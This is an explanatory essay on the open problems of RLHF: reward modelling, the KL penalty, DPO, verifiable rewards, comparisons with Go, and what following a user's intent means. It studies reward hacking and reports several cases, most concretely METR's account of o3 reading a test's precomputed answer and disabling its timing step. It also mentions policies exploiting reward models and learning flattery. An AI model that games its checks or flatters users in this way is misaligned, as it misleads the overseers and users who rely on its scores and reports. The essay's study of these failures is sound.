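# Using subjective human feedback as the reward for aligning language models with intent: the open problems

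## How human judgements become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's opinions of its answers. People read two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their picks, and developers then train the language model to write answers that this second model scores highly. OpenAI made the method famous in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions instead of just continuing a text. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat among the models trained partly with RLHF.

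Developers adopted RLHF because people recognise a good answer more easily than they can define one. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, gives the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. One candidate answer opens with the Apollo program and its successful lunar landing, while the other describes people building a special rocket. Almost anyone can pick the better one, but it is far harder to write a rule that gets this case right and also works for thousands of other requests, about cover letters or tax forms for example. People could instead write ideal answers for the model to copy, but comparing two answers is often much easier than writing one, according to Liu, Shi and Sun's (2026) survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It is also hard for a model that learns only from demonstrations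 to outperform the demonstrator, according to Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the idea of learning a reward from human judgements to two groups who, in 2011, independently proposed inferring a goal from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. Researchers had it working on simulated robots and Atari games by 2017, and on language models by 2019.

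### Policy, reward and reinforcement learning

A policy is a rule that sets how likely each possible action is in a given situation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* starts with the example of a thermostat, whose situation is the room's temperature and whose actions are turning the heater on or off. A reward is a number that scores what the policy did, with higher numbers being better. For the thermostat, it might measure how close the room stays to 70°F. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to increase the reward. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off more or less at random, and the training algorithm makes the choices that earned more reward more likely. After many rounds, the policy turns the heater on when the room is cold and keeps it off when the room is warm.

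With a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is an entire response. The policy is the model itself, which gives every possible response to a prompt some probability, built up token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thermostat's designer can write the reward in a line of code, but nobody has such a line for "be helpful". RLHF instead gets the reward from a reward model, which is trained on people's choices to give each response a score.

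### The InstructGPT recipe

The standard account of the procedure is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI. They used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, and took most of their prompts from those that customers had typed into an OpenAI test page. About 57% of those prompts were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, and about 18% were for classification and question answering, where an answer key might exist.

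The contractors first wrote demonstrations, which are examples of good responses. The team had demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them using ordinary supervised learning, which raises the probability of the text the person wrote. The resulting model, before any preference training, is the base policy.

Annotators (contractors who judge model responses for training data) then ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36. Comparisons from the same ranking are not independent, and when the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The team therefore kept all the comparisons from one prompt together as a single training item. The reward model was a language model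 with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion, because training a reward model at the larger size proved unstable.

The last step, reinforcement learning, used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it in place of the contractors, and the episode ends. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, keeping each update small. Ouyang and colleagues note that a developer can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the improved policy, but most of their own comparisons came from the supervised models. The reward model was therefore trained mainly on responses written before the policy was optimised against it.

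(It worked, in the sense that contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger.)

### From votes to scores

A comparison records only which response won. To get from there to a score, the reward model needs a theory of how scores produce choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The chance that an annotator prefers A to B is

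$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. As A's score rises further above the other score, the probability approaches 100% without reaching it.

Training looks for the scores under which the recorded choices were least surprising. For a comparison in which the annotator preferred the response y_w (the winner) to y_l (the loser), the loss is

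$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is about 0.11 if the reward model gave the response the human preferred a 90% chance of winning, and 2.30 if it gave that response 10%. Minimizing the average loss over the whole dataset is logistic regression on differences between responses.

Suppose four annotators see the same pair of responses and three choose A. If d is A's score minus B's, the total loss is −3 log σ(d) − log σ(−d), which is smallest when σ(d) = 3/4, or d = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If all four had chosen A, the loss would keep shrinking as d grew, and only the limits of the network and its training would limit the gap.

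Real datasets have fewer labels per pair than this example. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each, so their training data would seldom have included a split vote on one pair. Their reward model still learns intermediate reward gaps because the same parameters have to fit thousands of roughly similar pairs with conflicting labels.

Scores of 1.10 and 0 fit the vote exactly as well as scores of 101.10 and 100. Comparisons determine the differences between scores for the same prompt but not their absolute level, which can vary separately for each prompt. A high score on one prompt and a low score on another therefore don't by themselves show which request the model served better. Ouyang and colleagues set the level by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

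### Training against the score

One might now simply tell the training algorithm to find whatever response scores highest. In practice developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy. With π for the policy and π₀ for the base policy, the quantity that training maximises is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

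The first term is the expected reward: the average score of the responses the policy writes. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. To compute it, take the responses the policy now writes and average the logarithm of how much more probable each has become than it was under the base policy. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number β is the optimisation strength: a large β makes the penalty cheap and pushes the policy hard towards reward. (Papers on RLHF mostly give the letter β to the weight on the penalty itself, which is the inverse, 1/β, of the strength in this formula.)

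*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the policy's answers, which would collapse to a single high-scoring answer if the policy only maximised reward.

The three-to-one vote illustrates the trade-off. Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, the base policy produces each half the time, A scores 1.10, B scores 0, and β is 1.

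| How often the policy writes A | Expected reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 75% | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.41 |

Writing A every time earns the most reward and still comes out worse than no training at all. The best policy writes A 75% of the time, and this is no accident of the numbers. The objective has an exact solution:

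$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

To get the probability of a response under π*, its probability under the base policy is multiplied by exp(β × reward). The result is then divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of π*, the objective is (1/β) log Z(x) minus (1/β) times the KL divergence between π and π*. Only the KL term depends on π, and it is zero exactly when π equals π*.

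Adding a constant to every score on a prompt doesn't change the policy, because the constant cancels in Z(x), so the reward model's arbitrary absolute level does no harm here. A response that the base policy would never write keeps zero probability whatever its score, because this kind of training reweights what the model can already produce. The value of β determines how much of a split among annotators survives. If the base policy is equally likely to write A and B, the three-to-one vote gives odds of 3^β to 1 in favour of A. These odds match the vote at β = 1, rise to nine to one at β = 2, and reach 243 to one at β = 5, where B, which a quarter of the annotators preferred, has almost disappeared.

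Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, because it sums over every possible text, so the recipe needs PPO to approach the solution by trial and error. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this by rearranging the formula to give the reward in terms of the optimal policy. Z(x) then cancels out of the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. Their method, DPO, can therefore train the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It became very popular with developers of open models. DPO is much simpler, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry model and all its assumptions about what a comparison means.

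### Three assumptions about the annotators

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, spell out those assumptions: each annotator has a preference about the responses, the annotation task captures it, and pooling the answers recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. All three are visible in the formula, where the score r(x, y) depends only on the prompt and the response, not on who was judging, on what day, or how the question was put. The logistic curve models any effect of those factors on a choice as chance.

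The three-to-one vote could have come about in different ways. All four annotators may lean mildly towards A, so that each would choose it three times out of four. Three may firmly prefer A while the fourth just as firmly prefers B. Or two may prefer A while the other two had no opinion, clicked at random and happened to split. A developer who knew which case held would probably want to respond differently to each, but the reward model receives the same fitted gap of 1.10 in all three.

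Casper and colleagues describe the same idealisation from the engineering side. The usual formalism assumes one human whose desires fit some reward function, and models feedback as that human's response to examples plus random noise. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace this idealisation back through Bentham's calculus of pleasures to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662. They list what RLHF inherited along the way, including the premises that preferences exist, that numbers can measure them, and that more reward means better behaviour. The optimisation methods came from control theory, where a designer usually knows what counts as success, such as minimum energy use. RLHF applies much the same methods to language, where there is no such clear notion of success.

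Ghafouri and colleagues still consider the model a reasonable approximation when annotators understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views, and answer through an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons plausibly meet these conditions, especially where one response is clearly better. They doubt the approximation for ambiguous and value-laden requests.

### Preference training in 2026

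RLHF is now one part of post-training, which is what developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture from December, Lambert (2026) divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward comes from an automated check, such as whether the unit tests pass, the proof checker accepts the proof, or the final answer matches a known one. Such a check takes almost no resources to run and returns the same score every time, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that the policy can exploit. *What Broke & Why* (2026) therefore advises developers to make a task verifiable whenever they can, but concedes that this mostly doesn't work for open-ended helpfulness.

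Training has shifted quickly towards verifiable rewards. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs and then a small run of verifiable-reward training on about 10,000 prompts. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek put large-scale training on verifiable rewards at the centre of its R1 model, though it kept preference reward models for general requests in the final stage. Lambert reproduces estimates by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. The big runs Lambert describes train agents across roughly a million task environments, so this growth is not growth in RLHF. But computing is a poor measure of influence, because no unit test could have shaped how a model advises someone on a difficult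 letter.

Even for requests like that one, developers now rely less on human comparisons and more on AI judges, language models that compare or score responses in place of a person. They often give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists human feedback, verifiable rewards and rubrics as sources of reward, and *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes training on rubrics as increasingly the default for open-ended tasks. DeepSeek has gone further than most developers. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it uses rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it has dropped the conventional reward model, and the policy judges responses itself using rubrics. The same training improves both its judging and its writing. This still required human annotations, but only a small, varied set.

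## Why a conversation is not scored like a game

Reinforcement learning became well known through games. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, after playing huge numbers of games against itself and learning to favour the moves that led to wins. RLHF uses the same kind of training for conversation. But Go has four features that conversation mostly lacks: fixed rules, a clear end, a result that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and as much practice as the developer's computing power allows. Suppose, for example, that someone asks a language model: "My colleague Dana's father died last week. Write her a short note from me."

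The rules of Go fit on a page and determine which moves are legal in any position. Condolence notes have conventions, such as keeping the note short and leaving out work, but these vary with the country, the office and how well the two people know each other, and good writers sometimes break them. A joke about how badly the recipient's late father fished would be wrong in most notes but might be the best line in a particular one.

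Training on conversation has a terminal state in the formal sense, because the training episode ends when the response does. In Go, nothing that happens after the last move can change who won. But when a model writes a note for a user to send to Dana, the outcome depends on what happens after the response ends. The user still has to read the note, perhaps fix a line, and send it. Dana then has to open it, and weeks may pass before anyone can tell whether it helped, so a score given at the last token is a forecast.

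When two annotators disagree about which note is kinder, they can't settle it by counting, the way two Go players can recount the board when they disagree about the result.

Games and conversations differ most in how a model can practice them. AlphaGo needed only computing power to play against itself, and every game ended in a real win or loss. A policy can generate a million condolence notes almost as easily, but testing one means sending it to a grieving person. That person can't read a thousand versions, and reading the first changes how they read the second. RLHF gets around this with a reward model, which can score a million notes without a human reader. The policy can then practice without limit, but each attempt is scored by a prediction of what an annotator would have chosen.

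Some requests to a language model are much more like Go, because a program can mark the answer. In *Lecture 5*, Lambert gives the example of asking for the sum of all primes below 20, and contrasts it with a request to explain opportunity cost, which someone has to judge.

### Karpathy's AlphaGo trained on opinions

The best-known version of the comparison with Go comes from Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI and Tesla. In *RLHF is just barely RL*, which he posted on X in August 2024 and called a rant, he imagines training AlphaGo the way developers train chatbots.

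The real AlphaGo was rewarded for winning. In Karpathy's hypothetical version, the developers instead show people pairs of board positions and ask which one they like better. After, say, 100,000 comparisons, they train a reward model to agree with the average human judgement, which he calls a "vibe check". AlphaGo then learns to play moves that lead to boards the reward model scores highly.

Karpathy gives two reasons why this would not have produced anything interesting. The first is that people's impression of a position is a poor guide to who will win from it, so even a perfect imitation of their taste would reward the wrong thing. The second, which he considers much worse, is that the reward model is an enormous network trained on a limited set of positions, so reinforcement learning would quickly find bizarre boards that happen to score very highly. If the developers added those boards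 to the data, it would find others.

Karpathy then argues that a language model's reward model is a vibe check in the same way. It predicts which answers people tend to like, while the actual objective is to solve their problem. It also gives some bad outputs high scores by accident in the same way, so developers have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps, before the policy starts answering prompts with strings of "The the the". Karpathy still thinks RLHF is worth doing, but he doesn't think it counts as reinforcement learning in the sense that AlphaGo's training did.

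AlphaGo did use a neural network, called the value network, to estimate the chance of winning from each board position. But DeepMind trained it on the results of games AlphaGo had played against itself, so if it overrated some kind of position, further games could expose the error. The problem with Karpathy's version is therefore that no real result ever corrects the score, not that the score is learned.

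Karpathy's two objections, that a reward model can give high scores by accident and that it is a misleading proxy, don't apply equally well to language. The first applies to any task, because a reward model only predicts people's opinions and can be badly wrong about them, as when it gives a high score to an answer that consists of "the". The second applies only when there is some fact to compare the impression with, as a good-looking board position can be compared with who wins the game. Karpathy asks how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article, answering a slightly ambiguous question about a software installation, telling a joke, or rewriting Java code in Python. The Java example seems out of place, since a developer can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. For the joke, it is hard to say what a laugh would be a poor proxy for.

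Karpathy also wrote that nobody had convincingly shown "actual" reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain, at scale. Five months later, DeepSeek's R1 showed reinforcement learning at scale, but mainly on problems with checkable answers. Karpathy still had some doubts. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"* reports that he later called reward functions "super sus", meaning unreliable and easy to game, and that he saw more promise in interactive environments, where a model acts and gets feedback from the results.

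### Crowdworkers as opponents

In a thought experiment from an AI safety forum, a version of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, plays all its games against paid crowdworkers instead of itself. The crowdworkers range from beginners to experts. They supply all of the program's experience, but the rules of Go still decide who wins. The program would learn to exploit weaknesses in their play, including with strategies none of them had thought of, rather than imitate them or take their advice.

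This AlphaZero could therefore become far better than the people it learned from, which Karpathy's AlphaGo could not, but the crowdworkers would have less control over how it plays. Suppose they want it to play more cautiously. In RLHF, annotators would simply pick the more cautious of two options. The crowdworkers would have to wait for a cautious move and then start losing on purpose, which does nothing if the program was certain to win anyway. It is also hard to lose slightly, in proportion to how cautious a move was. And because caution shows over a whole game, no single move is the obvious one to reward.

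Human opinions therefore look more useful for conversation than they do in Karpathy's post. They are a poor way to find a strong move in a game, but people can use them to tell a model fairly directly how to behave. For example, someone who wants a condolence note without advice can choose that note over one that includes advice.

### Rewards that arrive afterwards

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) take the argument beyond games. They object to human feedback largely because of its timing. For example, an expert judges a health assistant's advice before anybody has followed it. They call this prejudgement and argue that it usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because raters will mark down a strategy that is better than they realise, and the agent won't learn it.

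Silver and Sutton would rather take the reward from consequences. A health assistant could learn from the user's resting heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and an agent working on climate change from measured carbon dioxide. People can also supply such rewards. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, and Silver and Sutton expect that report to lead to better help than an expert's opinion of the recipe. They object to human judgement only when it comes before the consequences.

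Dana is the person who can judge the condolence note afterwards. If a developer could somehow collect her reaction and use it as the reward, she would be part of the environment, like the crowdworkers who play against AlphaZero, and the policy would learn whatever raises her reported reaction. That might be real comfort, flattery, or a note so needy that she feels obliged to answer warmly. Her report would be much closer to what the user cares about than a stranger's guess, but the policy could still learn to exploit it.

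Silver and Sutton accept that no single measured signal can represent everything a user might want. They sketch a system in which a neural network combines measurements into a reward for each goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and adjust the combination over time using the user's reported satisfaction. They suggest that a small amount of human data could then support a large amount of learning from measurements. That seems sensible for fitness, but a subjective judgement still determines what the measurements are for. For the condolence note, it is hard to name any measurements to combine, except perhaps whether Dana replied and how fast.

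Someone who asks for a joke wants to laugh, so for jokes the human reaction is the goal itself. But it matters whose reaction it is. An annotator who laughs at a joke comes close to the real outcome. An annotator who rates the condolence note is a stranger paid to imagine how Dana would feel. An annotator who rates tax advice may be responding to how clear and confident it sounds, when the user needs the tax office to accept the return.

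### Judges who couldn't write the answer

Karpathy's favourite explanation for why RLHF helps at all is that choosing the best of several answers is easier than writing one. By choosing repeatedly, annotators can train a policy to write better answers than they could write themselves. The policy stops improving only when they can no longer tell which answer is better.

How soon that happens depends on the task. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (Wei, 2025) gives several examples. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. A team of engineers needs years to build a website like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. However, fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. Researchers disagree about which kind of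 case is typical. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* attributes most of its author's disagreement with Paul Christiano, one of the originators of RLHF, to Christiano's belief (as the author understands it) that checking solutions is generally easy.

The condolence note is easy to judge as a piece of writing, but an annotator who has never met Dana, however skilful, would find it almost impossible to judge as a note to her.

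### When the check is wrong

Verifiable rewards can fail too. In June 2025, the evaluation group METR described a run in which OpenAI's o3 model had to write a fast version of a program. Its code searched the running test for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, returned that answer, and disabled a step the grader needed to time the code accurately, so the score did not measure whether o3 could write fast code.

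An answer key can also be wrong when nobody is gaming it. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research-level calculations in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, but the team had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong. When they went back to the physicists who had contributed the problems, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in each case. Using the original keys as training rewards would have penalised the model for correct answers.

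Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same thing on a much larger scale. Physicists went through six well-known physics benchmarks and looked at cases where the grading had gone against the model. On the three benchmarks drawn from existing exercises and exams, 148 of the 152 cases they audited turned out to be faults in the question, the key or the grader. In one, the model had given the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), the key had √6P/18, and the automatic grader gave no credit, although the two expressions are equal. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit. (The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the audit also cut the number of questions from 202 to 116.)

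Even proof checkers have bugs. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and other checkers within a short time. Some began to worry that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner hasn't seen an agent try this without being told to, but he still wrote a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness.

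A reward computed by a program can be wrong, but in all of these cases someone could demonstrate the mistake. Anyone who knows algebra can confirm that the two rope tensions are equal, and the physicists could redo their calculations. When two annotators disagree about a condolence note, the developer can ask a third, but this adds another opinion without demonstrating that either of the first two was mistaken.

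### What checkable rewards had achieved by late 2026

Despite these failures, computed rewards proved sturdy enough to train on much harder than learned ones. Lambert notes that developers who trained models on single-turn mathematics usually dropped the penalty for leaving the base policy, because verifiable rewards resist over-optimisation. (The penalty has since been creeping back for agents that work through long tasks, where developers want it for stability.)

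Mathematics shows the effect most clearly. Silver and Sutton write that DeepMind's AlphaProof began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a formal proving system. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its task is almost the same as playing Go, since the rules are fixed, each proof has a definite end, checking a proof requires no opinion, and only computing power limits practice.

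By November 2026, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude and released the proof on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, several independent checkers had accepted the exported proof, and two tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs all 175,187 modules compiling without error.

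The proof could be checked without anyone liking it or even following it. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran those checks, said that much work remained to understand its details, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Annotators probably could not choose between two proofs of that length on their merits.

People still had to judge whether the formal statement was the one mathematicians had in mind, because a proof checker can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement as written. The first of the Lean community's criteria was therefore that experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement. They could do that because the statement is short and mathematicians agree on what it should mean. A user who asks for a condolence note hasn't written down a comparable statement of what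 they want.

None of this shows how Anthropic trained Claude. The checks certify only the proof, so the Riemann result is weaker evidence for verifiable rewards than AlphaProof, whose training method Silver and Sutton describe. Lambert calls the clean split between subjective and verifiable scoring useful for teaching but rare in practice, where developers mix several kinds of reward. When developers trained reasoning models on correct answers, the models sometimes switched into Chinese or French halfway through their reasoning. The final answer could still be right, so checking it did not penalize the switch. DeepSeek and others added a separate reward for staying in one language.

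### Have skills without a check fallen behind?

Jason Wei generalized this pattern into what he calls verifier's law. He claims that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He names five properties that make a task easy to train on: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

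A reward model can score condolence notes quickly, handle any number of them, and rank them. It can't make everyone agree on what a good note is, and it is uncertain how closely its scores track quality. Wei points out that developers can sometimes make a task easier to check by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a good set of tests. Writing a rubric is a similar step for open-ended requests, but someone still has to decide whether a note meets a criterion such as "warm without being intrusive".

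Wei predicted a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at tasks it can verify. His main evidence is that most of the benchmarks researchers had proposed were easy to verify, and that AI had solved them. This supports his claim about verifiable tasks. But researchers build benchmarks for things they can score, as Wei notes, so solved benchmarks are weak evidence of how fast unscored skills were improving.

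Chandra and colleagues observe that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics but have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, even though the best agents now match world experts at concrete calculation. They think this is because a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research. Somebody first has to choose a question worth asking and, if it proves too hard, find a simpler one that is just as interesting. In their experience, agents are bad at changing direction in this way. When physicists ask agents for new problems, the agents tend to dwell on details that a person would find dull. Physicists largely agree on which problems are interesting, but nobody can compute that judgment.

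That fits Wei's prediction well, but it is weak evidence. Chandra and colleagues say they can't quantify these impressions and that other researchers may have had different experiences. Physics also differs from mathematics in ways unrelated to training rewards, since its theories have to describe the physical world as well as be consistent. The audit by Ansari and colleagues is another reason for caution about any apparent lag. Physics scores had made models look weak at advanced problems, but much of that apparent weakness came from faults in the questions and the grading. Researchers could discover this because the problems had right answers to check against. They would have no such way to tell a lagging model from a faulty measure when judging taste in problems or tact in a letter.

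## What it means for a model to follow someone's intent

A person's intent is what they want from a request, including what they leave unsaid. Someone who asks for a condolence note may not say that it should be sympathetic, but a model that wrote a cold one would have failed. Developers often describe RLHF as a way to make models follow intent. In training, though, the model is rewarded with a score fitted to other people's choices between responses, and those choices could reflect several things besides the user's intent.

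### Six possible targets

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could align with. For many requests, such as asking for the capital of Peru, all six lead to the same answer. But they lead to different answers in cases like the following.

Marek, who has never run a business, shows a language model his plan for a coffee kiosk and says, "Tell me what's great about my business plan." The plan leaves out the rent, and with rent included the kiosk would lose money every month. He is putting in his savings, his aunt is lending him the rest, and he meets the bank on Thursday.

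| Target | What the model goes by | What Marek gets |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The words he typed | A list of strengths, with nothing about rent |
| Expressed intentions | What he meant by those words | Encouragement if he wants courage for Thursday, or a check if he wants to know whether the plan is ready |
| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour suggests he likes | Warmer praise, if he has rated flattering answers highly before |
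| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and informed | The missing rent, before the bank finds it |
| Interests | What is objectively good for him | Perhaps advice to keep his savings, even if he would knowingly take the risk |
| Values | What the model morally ought to do, as Marek or his society defines it | An honest account, with some concern for the aunt |

Gabriel raises difficulties for all six. Following instructions literally can produce results the person didn't want, as when King Midas's wish was granted and his food turned to gold. Following intentions is better, but people can intend something foolish or harmful, and Marek may sincerely want only praise.

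Developers can observe revealed preferences, but the same behaviour can fit many different goals. If a user closes the chat after the model criticises their plan, they may hate criticism, or they may have left to fix the plan. Gabriel adds that people choose things that harm them, that some want to harm others, and that people who have had little come to want less. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that, for reasons like these, revealed preferences are not enough.

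Asking what Marek would want if he were informed removes mistakes like the missing rent. But someone has to decide what counts as informed, and a well-informed person can still want to hurt himself or cheat his aunt. Marek's interests seem less open to dispute, because people broadly agree on the main parts of a good life, such as health, security and relationships. But Gabriel's list also includes autonomy, so it isn't obvious that talking Marek out of his kiosk would be good for him. Something can also be in Marek's interest and still wrong his aunt.

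Gabriel favours aligning AI with values, in the form of principles that leave people room to direct the system but limit what it may do to them and others. Developers then have to decide which principles to use and who chooses them.

Intent as defined here is closest to what Gabriel calls expressed intentions. If Marek knows about the rent and still wants a pep talk, a model that lectures him on cash flow is not following his intent, though it may be serving his interests.

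### What people leave unsaid

People leave out constraints they take for granted. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes a test conversation in which a simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model also converted everything to lower case and deleted common words such as "the". The user had asked for neither change and had to correct the model.

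People often leave their purpose and the tone they want out of a prompt, too. An experienced founder who types the same sentence as Marek while drafting a sales slide wants only a list of strengths. Marek might accept a remark about rent from a friendly adviser but feel brushed off if the same remark came first and without a kind word.

Circumstances can also change what someone wants while their general preferences stay the same. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether models account for this, using 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair had the same request and the same remembered user preference, but the preference should have guided the answer in only one. Eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, wrote fitting answers to both situations in only 3.6% to 18.3% of the scored pairs. They mostly applied the preference both times.

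In one of these pairs, the user is at a market and wants a recommendation, but will drink coffee only if it is single-origin and poured by hand. When the user had enough credit, Claude Opus 5 sensibly recommended the pour-over. When the credit covered only the self-serve urn, it recommended skipping the urn and going to another shop. The AI judge marked the second answer as a failure. But some people who are that particular about coffee would surely agree with Claude, and the test has no user to ask. Lu and colleagues also left out answers that offered one option for each possible circumstance, though such answers are sometimes reasonable. The low scores are good evidence that models lean too heavily on remembered preferences, but weaker evidence of how often a real user would have been disappointed.

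Users form some of their wishes only after they make a request. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions are parts of larger plans, which people leave incomplete and fill in as they go. Wu and colleagues likewise note that users sometimes start a conversation with an imprecise idea of what they need. Marek may have no view on whether he wants a loan or a partner until the model mentions partners, in which case he had no intent on that point for the model to follow when he typed his request.

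### The annotator is not the user

In InstructGPT's training method, customers wrote most of the prompts and contractors judged the answers. A contractor comparing two answers to Marek would see his sentence and perhaps his plan, but would not know about the aunt or Thursday. The contractor would have to guess why Marek was asking, and annotators disagree partly because they guess differently. The contractor also would not find out what happened at the bank.

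Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that annotators are usually judging how good a response is as assistance, not reporting what they would want as users. Developers ask them whether the response is helpful, truthful or harmless, so an annotator who loves flattery can still give a flattering answer a low rating.

This distance from the user also has an advantage. Marek might well pick the answer that praises the kiosk, while a stranger with no stake in it is more likely to reward the one that mentions rent. But the stranger can't tell whether the user is Marek or the founder with the sales slide, so a reward model trained on such judgements learns what suits the person annotators typically imagine.

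### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target even when developers measure them perfectly. They oppose a view they call preferentism, which holds roughly that a person's preferences adequately represent their values, and that an AI system is aligned when it satisfies those preferences.

One objection to using preferences as the reward is that a preference only ranks two options and leaves out the reason. Suppose two annotators prefer the same answer, one because it is honest and the other because it is short. Their comparisons are identical, but they would disagree about a long honest answer. People build their preferences from reasons and values, so a model that learns only the rankings may extend them to new cases in ways the annotators would reject.

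They also argue that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be weighed on a common scale. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may have no preference between the two without finding them equally good.

A single score can't express that someone is unable to rank two options. If Marek can't rank the kiosk against his current job, a raise of €100 a year at that job might not help him decide. If equal scores stood for "can't rank", the kiosk would score the same as the job without the raise and the same as the job with it. The job would then have the same score with or without the raise, even though Marek prefers to have the raise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that scores work well enough for narrow matters, such as groceries or travel plans,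 where people are willing to trade one value off against another.

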